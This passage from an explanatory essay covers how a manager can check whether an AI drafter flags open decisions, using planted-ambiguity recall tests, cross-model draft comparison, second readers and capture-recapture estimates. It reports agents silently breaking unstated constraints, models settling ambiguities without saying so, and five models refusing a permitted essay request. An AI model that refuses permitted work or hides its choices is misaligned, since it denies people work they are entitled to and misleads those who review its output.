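Such blind spots do seem to exist. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks and used seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. The study tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls). It ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

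The researchers didn't answer the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version. This raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a constraint was missing. Those gains imply that agents asked in at least 24% of runs with a missing goal and in roughly 4% of those with a missing constraint.

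Some of the missing constraints may be unfair tests, since an agent can hardly ask about every rule that might exist. One version of a scheduling task, for example, left out a rule against opening certain protected files. However, the estimated gain was just as small when the instructions mentioned a restriction but didn't make clear how far it went. In the runs with a missing constraint, agents finished 78% of the tasks, and they broke the unstated constraint in every run they finished. Similarly, a drafter may ask the manager which document she wants but never ask whether the company refuses to pay for alcohol.

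### Measuring recall with planted ambiguities

The manager can estimate her drafter's recall by planting ambiguities herself, as researchers do. She could take old notes for which colleagues have already settled every question and write two versions of each, one complete and one with a single detail missing or vague. For example, "Employees on the payroll may claim meals" might become "staff may claim meals". The drafter works on each version in a separate conversation, with its usual prompt. If the prompt mentioned possible gaps, she would be measuring how well the drafter finds them when told to look.

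She has to check that each planted gap is a real choice with consequences. Stoisser and colleagues screened 149 data-science tasks and rejected 37. In some, a clue elsewhere still revealed which column to predict. In others, the required answer format made the metric obvious, or a different metric wouldn't have changed what a competent solver did. Deleting the receipt limit from the manager's note would fail in the same way if the attached claim form still included "receipts needed over £25".

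*LHAW* deliberately removes details from tasks, then has agents attempt each altered task several times to test how much the gap matters. If no attempt succeeds, the gap is critical. If some attempts succeed but others reach different results, the gap matters at least some of the time. If every attempt reaches the right result, the gap is harmless.

The repeated runs also help catch edits that create a different but complete task. Changing "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users" removes information but leaves nothing unclear, so a drafter that doesn't flag age hasn't missed anything. Of 233 altered office tasks, the researchers discarded 18 for this reason. Deleting "over five hours" from the expenses note would have the same effect, because "staff may claim meals on trips" is a complete rule.

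Agreement between agents is weaker evidence that a gap is harmless. Every agent may guess a limit of £25 because that figure is common. If the original note also had £25, the test will classify the gap as harmless, even though the next manager may want £40. A person should therefore look at the gaps that the agents appear to fill easily.

Scoring should use only what the drafter delivers, including its closing message, and not the trace. A warning counts only if it names the planted decision, so a general request to check the policy carefully doesn't count. If the drafter raises the same point about the complete version, the warning is false. Comparing each pair therefore shows whether the drafter recognised the gap or asks about contractors every time.

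Suppose the drafter flags 6 of 20 plants. Its measured recall is 30%, but 20 plants leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Stoisser and colleagues use for their own small samples, runs from

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *w*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) to (*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *w*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share flagged, *n* is the number of plants, *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and *w* is *z* times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*². For 6 of 20, it runs from about 15% to 52%. If the manager's next draft has no warnings, the expected number of missed decisions is 3.9 at the bottom of that range and 1.4 at the top.

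With 60 of 200 plants flagged, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%. Even if the drafter flagged all 20 of 20 plants, the lower limit would be about 84%. The calculation treats the plants as independent, so the interval will be too narrow if she puts all 20 into four notes and the drafter tends to catch either all or none of the plants in a note.

The test has to use the same model and software as the real work. In *AM-Bench*, agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of the runs with unclear instructions, averaged over the five models. In the other three harnesses, the averages were between 8.5% and 10.7%. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, so a recall figure measured in a chat window may not apply when the same model works inside an office program.

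### Planted gaps and natural ones

A drafter may find planted gaps easier to notice than natural ones. A single gap stands out in a note that is otherwise complete, and an edit can leave odd traces, such as columns named "val_1" and "val_2". *LHAW* found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting a detail completely could make it easier to see that something was missing. All 285 tasks in its final collection use deletion. The manager's note has a vague phrase, "larger amounts", which seems clear until someone has to apply it. Recall measured on deletions could therefore overstate how often a drafter would flag gaps like this one.

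The number of details removed matters too. When *LHAW* removed one detail from tool-use tasks, being able to ask the user raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 42 points when it removed two. The researchers think this is probably because the user had more to contribute. Larger gaps may also be easier to notice, in which case a test using notes with many details missing would overstate how well the drafter spots gaps.

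Another risk is that language models often help to write the planted gaps, and a model may choose kinds that it and related models can recognise. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the unclear versions for *AM-Bench* and was also one of the models tested, while Claude Opus 4.7 edited the prompts for the data-science tasks. Stoisser and colleagues had models from other companies check their planted gaps, but they acknowledge that those models might have proposed different ones. People reviewed the gaps in both studies, which helps to catch bad ones, but the sets may still lack some kinds of gap.

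Planted gaps can also be harder to notice than natural ones. In one task, Stoisser and colleagues replaced the description of the metric with "a standard evaluation procedure for this task", which reads as if nothing were missing. Some natural gaps are much more obvious, such as a figure marked "to be confirmed", and the manager's notes may contain several of those.

None of these studies compares the same drafter's recall on planted and natural gaps, so it is unknown whether planted gaps overstate or understate recall on natural ones. The manager can reduce this error by planting gaps like those that caused trouble in her earlier notes. For example, if colleagues once had to ask whether train travel counted, she can leave the same kind of question open in a note about overnight stays. She should also report recall separately for each kind of gap where she has enough examples, since an average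 can hide a kind that the drafter often misses.

### When few warnings deserve trust

A closely specified request is one good reason to expect few open decisions. Suppose the manager fills in a form that asks who may claim, how to count the hours, what limit applies and whether it is per meal or per day. If she expects half an open decision on average, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, then even when a drafter with a recall of 0.3 gives no warnings, she should expect only about 0.3 missed decisions. Almost all of that reassurance comes from the form, because she would have expected 0.35 before the draft arrived.

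The person who wrote a request needs some evidence that it is closely specified, because she is badly placed to judge this herself. If she wrote "staff" and meant employees, the word looks clear to her because she knows what she meant. The number of questions colleagues asked about her earlier requests is a better guide.

The other good reason is high recall, measured on similar work. Suppose she expects six open decisions and the drafter's recall is 0.8. Before seeing the draft, she would expect 1.2 missed decisions. If the draft has no warnings, that number falls to 0.5. There is still a 35% chance that the drafter missed at least one decision, which may be acceptable for an internal memo but too high for a policy that governs thousands of claims.

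"Similar work" has to mean work with the same kind of unclear decision. Under the conservative prompt in the data-science tests, GPT-5.4 sometimes asked a question when the target was unclear but never when the metric was. Someone who had tested it only on unclear targets would have trusted it too much when it raised no question about the metric.

Having few warnings is weak evidence that a draft has few unclear decisions when the request is a line or two of everyday prose and nobody has measured what share of such decisions the drafter flags. The evidence is also weak when the prompt includes an instruction not to bother the manager with details, since that raises the drafter's threshold for warnings, or when she receives the policy without the drafter's message. That share also needs to be measured again for a new model or a new kind of document, even if the old drafter did well.

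### How readers take confident text

Readers of a draft rarely have a recall figure, so they judge it by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and from GPT-4o on trivia.

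When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey.

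Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure". They were also more confident in long explanations (roughly 60 to 115 words) than in short ones (24 to 34), though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If this carries over to drafts, a detailed expenses policy will seem more reliable than a short one even when the extra detail is guesswork.

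Plain statements, which express no level of confidence, may be the most persuasive. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people hard geography questions with the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". People chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. Averaged over four languages, they relied on answers with strong expressions of certainty about 65% of the time. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely even more on plain statements. An overview, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), also concludes that people hear plain statements as confident.

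A policy has to state its rules plainly, as in "Employees must attach a receipt for any meal that costs more than £25", because an accounts clerk can't apply a rule that begins "I think". The drafter therefore has to note any doubts outside the policy text, and a reader who finds no such notes will probably assume the £25 threshold is settled.

Hedging in the text also works less well in some languages than in others. The study's bilingual participants answered half the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese. A warning that names the open decision may work more consistently across languages than "perhaps", though the study didn't test that.

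Some people also say they would accept a finished report without checking it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Of these, 22 chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2. The ratings are stated intentions, and nobody completed a full review, so the ratings may not predict what people would do with a report that mattered to them.

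Readers can judge a model's answers better when its wording matches its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses in which the two happened to match. With these responses, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model, and when they overruled it, they were right only 33% of the time.

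The manager is in a stronger position than those participants because she knows whether she meant to include contractors. A warning about that choice would let her correct the draft at once, but without one she has no reason to check the draft against what she meant.

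## Finding open decisions the drafter did not flag

The manager can look for open decisions without relying on the drafter's account of its own work. She can compare its policy with other drafts written from the same note, or give the note and the policy to a second reader. These checks only produce candidates, and somebody still has to work out which are real open decisions and which are mistakes or matters of taste.

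### Comparing what the drafts decide

Suppose three models each draft an expenses policy from the manager's note. Their wording will differ in almost every sentence, so comparing the texts would bury the differences that matter. She can instead write a few test claims and check what each policy would do with them:

| Test claim | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee spends four hours with a client and two on trains, and claims a £15 lunch with a receipt | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
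| An employee spends seven hours with a client and claims a £22 lunch without a receipt | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| A contractor spends seven hours with a client and claims a £15 lunch with a receipt | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The drafts differ on the first claim because draft B doesn't count travel time, and on the second because draft C requires a receipt above £20 and the others above £25. All three reject the contractor's claim because every model took "staff" to mean employees, so comparing the drafts doesn't reveal that the meaning of "staff" is an open decision. The manager might still notice this, but only because she had to think of contractors to write the claim.

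Test claims written by hand can miss cases that matter, because they cover only what the person writing them thinks of. She needs the check mainly to find the cases she didn't think of.

### Nine versions of the same law

A computer can find the test cases itself if the drafts are in logical form. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, did this with ten provisions of European Union law, including parts of the data protection regulation and the AI Act. The method has four steps:

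1. Nine models each turn a provision into a tree of conditions, joined by "and", "or" and their negations, that ends in a yes-or-no legal result.
2. Another model call matches the conditions that mean the same thing in different trees.
3. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, lists the smallest sets of facts on which two trees give opposite results.
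4. The software groups similar disagreements and picks one from each group, and a model writes it up as a short scenario for a lawyer.

The paper explains the third step with an invented rule that personal data must be deleted if (a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has asked for erasure. The rule has no "and" or "or" between the conditions. One tree treats either condition as enough and the other requires both, so they disagree whenever exactly one condition holds. In the resulting scenario, a hospital still has a patient's records after the retention period, but the patient never asked it to delete them. A lawyer can see the problem from this scenario without reading either tree.

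Nine trees for each of the ten provisions gave 360 pairs to compare. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 pairs that had too few conditions in common. About half of the other 304 disagreed on at least one case, including 58% of the pairs in the quarter with the most structure in common. A reviewer who compared only the outlines of two drafts would therefore miss many disagreements.

The grouping matters because some pairs disagreed on a single set of facts and one pair disagreed on 58,283. Grouping left 148 scenarios across the ten provisions, with a cap of 25 per provision.

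The paper doesn't count how many of the 148 came from real ambiguities. Of the two it examines in detail, only one did. The AI Act bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' trees classed such a system as banned when it was sold to the police, and four classed it as allowed. The split depends on whether the exception covers any police use or only police use of lawfully acquired data, and legal commentators disagree about the same clause. Someone with only one of the eight trees would have seen a definite answer.

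The second scenario, about a gym contract and the EU rule on unfair terms, exposed a mistake. Kimi K2.5 had joined two conditions with "and" where the law doesn't require both, so its tree wrongly cleared a clause that the other two trees in the comparison classified as unfair.

Kimi and GLM-5.1 also shared an error elsewhere in that provision. Both treated one way of showing that a term was not individually negotiated as the definition, so comparing their two trees couldn't reveal the error.

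The matching step also introduces errors. Vernie and Grabmair checked that the matching model gave consistent results, but they had no reference answers to test whether the matches were correct, and they noticed that it failed to pair some conditions it should have. The models also received each provision without the surrounding law, so some disagreements may concern points that another article settles.

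### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear rule

Most policies can't be reduced to yes-or-no conditions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) instead compares free-form responses to find unclear passages in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave.

The study started with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and used models to write requests that set two of them against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50% saving on IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values. The study measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for whichever value had the larger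 spread.

Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things, not because a specification is unclear. The more useful test therefore covered five OpenAI models, which all fall under the same published specification. Three judge models read the specification and decided whether each answer complied. The judges faulted all five answers in 9.7% of requests where the five models disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed little. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other, and the researchers found such contradictions when they read examples.

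Disagreement was therefore a good way to narrow the search, but it didn't show on its own that the specification was contradictory. In about nine out of ten high-disagreement requests, at least one answer passed. The 9.7% figure also depends on a majority vote of the judges. If one judge's objection is enough, it rises to 49.4%.

The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues treat this disagreement as another clue to where the specification is unclear. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while another objected that leaving out established science was inaccurate. The specification evidently didn't settle whether an omission can break the rule on accuracy. The manager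 could look for similar disagreements by asking several models whether a particular claim complies with her finished policy.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. In the researchers' view, the refusals broke the specification, under which models should present any point of view on request. A search for disagreement between the models would have missed this case.

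### When every draft agrees

Running one model several times is the cheapest way to get independent drafts, but it has a limit that the manager can calculate. Suppose a model takes "staff" to mean employees in 90% of its drafts and includes contractors in the rest. The chance that five drafts all exclude contractors is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

She would see no disagreement in 59% of such tests, although the decision is open. The chance of full agreement depends on how strongly the model prefers one reading:

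| Share of drafts with the preferred reading | Chance that 5 drafts agree | Chance that 20 drafts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | under 1% |
| 70% | 17% | under 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing the 10% reading at least once, she would need 29 drafts.

Running the same model again can expose an open decision only if the model sometimes resolves it differently. If every draft sets a £25 limit, for example, more runs won't show that the limit was a choice.

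Using different models helps when they tend to fill the same gap differently. If one model always writes £25 and another always writes £30, comparing one draft from each exposes the gap, which even a hundred drafts from the first model would not. All the drafts could still agree for the wrong reason, as they did about contractors in the first table.

### Examining the request and comparing attempts

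The alternative to drafting several times is to ask a model what is unclear in the manager's note. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) compared these approaches on 300 requests for database queries, which contained 1,550 known ambiguities. The models had to write the queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data.

For self-examination, a model read the request and the database description and was told to "List every ambiguity you can identify." For sampling, the model first wrote ten queries based on different interpretations, then listed the ambiguities that the differences revealed. The table gives recall in percent, and the last column counts ambiguities found by at least one method.

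| Model | Self-examination | Sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.5 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62.8 | 66.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.4 | 52.6 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 56.6 | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Liu and Erdelt argue that the methods complement each other because self-examination finds vague words in the request, while sampling finds choices that arise only when the model writes the code. For a request for figures about each dynasty in a museum's collection, GLM's self-examination flagged the choice of priority measure. Its sampled queries revealed a choice that nothing in the request would suggest, which was how to handle records that had no match in a related table. MiniMax found 38% of the ambiguities about combining tables by self-examination and 86% by sampling.

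This division has exceptions. Self-examination did better on sort order, which is also a choice about the code, and for Gemini, sampling had an advantage mostly in combining tables. Still, the expenses policy contains both kinds of decision. A careful reader of the note would notice that "larger amounts" is vague, but whether the limit applies per meal or per day may not come up until the drafter writes the rule.

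Sampling also failed in a way the manager could avoid. The models' questions rarely covered how many decimal places to use, even when their queries disagreed about it. The queries differed on rounding in 44% of the tasks where it was an open decision, and in 87% of the misses on those tasks, none of the model's questions concerned rounding. Liu and Erdelt suggest that the model treated rounding as cosmetic. When the manager has a model compare drafts, she should therefore ask for every difference in outcome and decide for herself which ones matter.

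These are probably the closest published figures to the recall of a model that has to list open decisions, but the models made their lists before choosing a final query, so they weren't reporting on finished work. The true recall may be somewhat higher, because the scoring often credited only one of two labels for the same missing concept. The study gives no false-warning rate for complete requests, though 90% to 98% of the questions from either method concerned a real ambiguity.

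Finding more ambiguities didn't necessarily lead to better queries. GLM's score for completed tasks rose from 13.0 to 20.4 out of 100 with self-examination alone, and to 20.2 with both self-examination and sampling. The agent could ask only a few questions, and the benchmark gives little weight to the kind of ambiguity that sampling helps find.

### A second reader

A second reader looks for problems in the finished draft. The easiest choice is the same model, but there is evidence that models overlook their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with identical errors, both in their own output and in text from someone else. It reports a "blind spot", which would be 0% if a model corrected its own errors as often as someone else's. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that didn't reason at length, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. Models corrected more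 of their own errors when made to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so they had the necessary knowledge.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed moving the draft into a new session so that the model treats it as outside text. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) weakened the evidence for this by reanalysing the earlier data without one run whose records might not have been genuine model output. On a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of findings that were correct, reviews in a new session got 28.6 and reviews in the original session got 27.1. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The manager may as well use a new session, since it takes no extra effort, but she shouldn't expect much from it.

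Song's main experiment tested whether a different model finds different faults. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces in Korean, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In the first round of reviews, Claude, working in new sessions, found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 57%. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 43%.

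GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, so this result isn't necessarily a reason to use another company's model. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Claude's first round was also its best, and it found only 37 and 29 errors in the other two. A program matched the findings to the errors, and Song didn't check the matches by hand.

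Reviewers found about half of the false facts, but Claude found only 19% of the missing functions and GPT-5.4 only 21%. An open decision that the drafter settled without saying so is more like an omission than a false statement, so second readers may find fewer of these decisions than their overall results suggest.

False alarms matter as well. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 difficult mathematics problems, then had different models accept or reject the same solutions:

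| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 1.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another company | 56% | 2% | 2.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model | 4% | 0% | undefined |

The d′ values, calculated from Tanveer's counts, measure how well each reviewer separated wrong answers from right ones. The model reviewing its own answers caught more errors because it rejected far more answers, both right and wrong. It also didn't overlook its own mistakes here, which suggests that the blind spot depends on how the text is presented. The other company's model separated right from wrong answers better, though its d′ is uncertain because it rejected only one right answer. Llama changed none of the final answers and doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for).

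Neither experiment involved unclear requests. A second reader of the expenses policy has no right answer to check a rule against and can only point out that the note doesn't settle the matter.

To find decisions the drafter did not flag, the second reader needs the manager's note as well as the policy. Song's new-session reviewers saw only the finished work, which is enough to catch a false fact. But a reader who sees only "£25" can't tell whether the manager chose it. She could therefore ask the second reader to find the words in her note that support each rule. The £25 limit has no source in the note, so this check should expose it. The rule that only employees may claim is harder to catch, because a reader who takes "staff" to mean employees will accept "staff" as its source.

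A human reader may be no more thorough than a model. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for reviews of research papers, found that one system built from language models identified 64% of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. Reviewers have limited time, though, and may not write down every flaw they see. A colleague may also know that contractors complained about expenses last year, which a model can't learn from a one-line note.

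### When the drafter and the checker disagree

Some systems automate the second reading by having one model draft, a second criticise the draft, and a third decide what to change. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tests whether the third model can settle a dispute about what a word means.

In one example, a medical assistant has to name the "previous dose" to return to if a higher dose causes problems. The patient went from 15 mg to 20 mg six weeks ago, and the assistant now proposes 25 mg. Its draft gives 20 mg as the dose to return to. The checker objects because the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg. The assistant is right, because returning to the previous dose means undoing the proposed change. In other versions, the draft gives 15 mg and the checker is right to object.

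The drafts and objections were fixed texts, so only the third model's judgement varied. Ekekezie scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong objections. A model that ignores the text would be expected to score 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with reasoning switched off, because it accepted every wrong objection and rejected most of the right ones. It scored 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at a low setting and cost $0.003 per decision, compared with $0.056 for GPT-5.2.

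Models that decided wrongly usually relied on the field's name. Many first wrote that going back normally means restoring the latest value, then dismissed the point. The test used only ten basic examples, all about the word "previous", and a model could get a perfect score by always choosing the value in the field for the current dose. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can settle such disputes in general.

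Every dispute in this test had a right answer in the text. But if the drafter excludes contractors and the checker objects that "staff" could include them, nothing in the manager's note would settle the question. A third model that has to pick a side will hide the open decision that the disagreement revealed, so the system should pass the dispute to the manager instead.

### Estimating what both readers missed

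Two readers' lists can also help the manager estimate how many open decisions both readers missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reader finds 8 open decisions in a longer note, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second reader found 4 of the first reader's 8, or half. If she also found half of all the open decisions, her 6 must be half of the total:

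8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The readers found 10 different decisions between them, so about 2 remain to be found. The manager can use the first reader's list, like a set of planted ambiguities, to measure the second reader's recall.

With such small numbers, one shared decision more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the readers had shared 3 decisions, the estimate would be 16 in total and 5 remaining. If they had shared 5, it would be 9.6 in total and less than 1 remaining. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), which discusses the method for inspections of software documents, puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors.

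The calculation also assumes that the readers find open decisions independently and that all open decisions are equally easy to notice. If both readers tend to miss the same ones, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the note has 6 more open decisions that neither reader would ever notice, such as who counts as staff. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 12 when the true total is 18.

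Song's experiment shows how inaccurate the formula can be. Of the 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102. The two models together found 85 different errors, so a user of the formula would expect 17 more, but 65 remained.

The estimate can be worse when both lists come from the same model. GLM's results in Liu and Erdelt's study imply that about 51% of the 1,550 ambiguities appeared on both the self-examination list and the sampling list. The formula would then estimate a total of about 1,110, with fewer than 30 missed by both methods, but both had missed more than 460. The scoring problem with paired labels accounts for part of this gap.

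The estimate can be too high if the readers look for different things. If one reader checks mainly for missing figures and the other for scope, they might share only one decision, and the formula would give 8 × 6 ÷ 1 = 48. False warnings also raise the estimate, because a mistaken entry usually appears on only one list. Before using the formula, the manager should remove false warnings and count "Who is staff?" and "Do contractors count?" as one decision.

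More elaborate versions of the method allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they account for differences in how easy faults are to find and in how good testers are at finding them. These versions need more readers, and they still can't count a decision that no reader would notice. When the readers are similar models, the manager should treat the estimate as a minimum, so she should keep looking if it is high and not take a low one as much reason to stop.

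### What the checks cost for the expenses policy

For the one-line expenses note, the manager could choose among these checks:

| Check | Model calls | What the manager does | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model lists the ambiguities in the note | 1 | Answers or dismisses each question | Choices that arise only when someone writes the rules, such as per meal or per day |
| One model writes five drafts, and another call compares their decisions | 6 | Rules on each case where the drafts differ | Any reading that the model nearly always picks |
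| Models from three companies write one draft each, and another call compares them | 4 | Rules on each case where the drafts differ | Readings that all three models share |
| A second model looks for the source of each rule in the note | 1 | Confirms the rules that have no source | A misreading of a word that is in the note |
| A colleague reads the note and the policy | 0 | Discusses the colleague's questions | Anything that the colleague also takes for granted |

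The model calls are the smaller part of the cost. In Liu and Erdelt's study, self-examination used about 10,000 tokens per request, mostly for the description of the database. Combining it with ten queries written in a single call used about 23,000. Writing the ten queries in separate calls used about 101,000 and did not clearly find more. Vernie and Grabmair used around 5 million tokens for their experiments on ten provisions. That many would be hard to justify for a lunch policy but might be reasonable for a tax rule.

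Her own time will usually cost more. Liu and Erdelt's combined method produced about ten distinct questions per request. At a minute each, she would spend about ten minutes answering them, including some that don't matter. Ranking them by expected loss, as with the drafter's own warnings, would put the questions about contractors and travel time ahead of the one about the file name.

A sensible start would be to ask one model to list the ambiguities in the note and another company's model to look for the source of each rule. The first might list travel time, and the second should expose the £25 limit. If the policy will govern thousands of claims, it is also worth getting two more drafts from other models and half an hour of a colleague's time. Ideally, the colleague would handle claims from contractors, since all the models may take "staff" to mean employees.

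The manager should keep the test claims on which the drafts disagreed and her rulings on them. She can add the clearest ones to the policy as examples for the accounts clerk. When a new model revises the policy next year, she can rerun the same claims to see whether the revision has changed any of her decisions.
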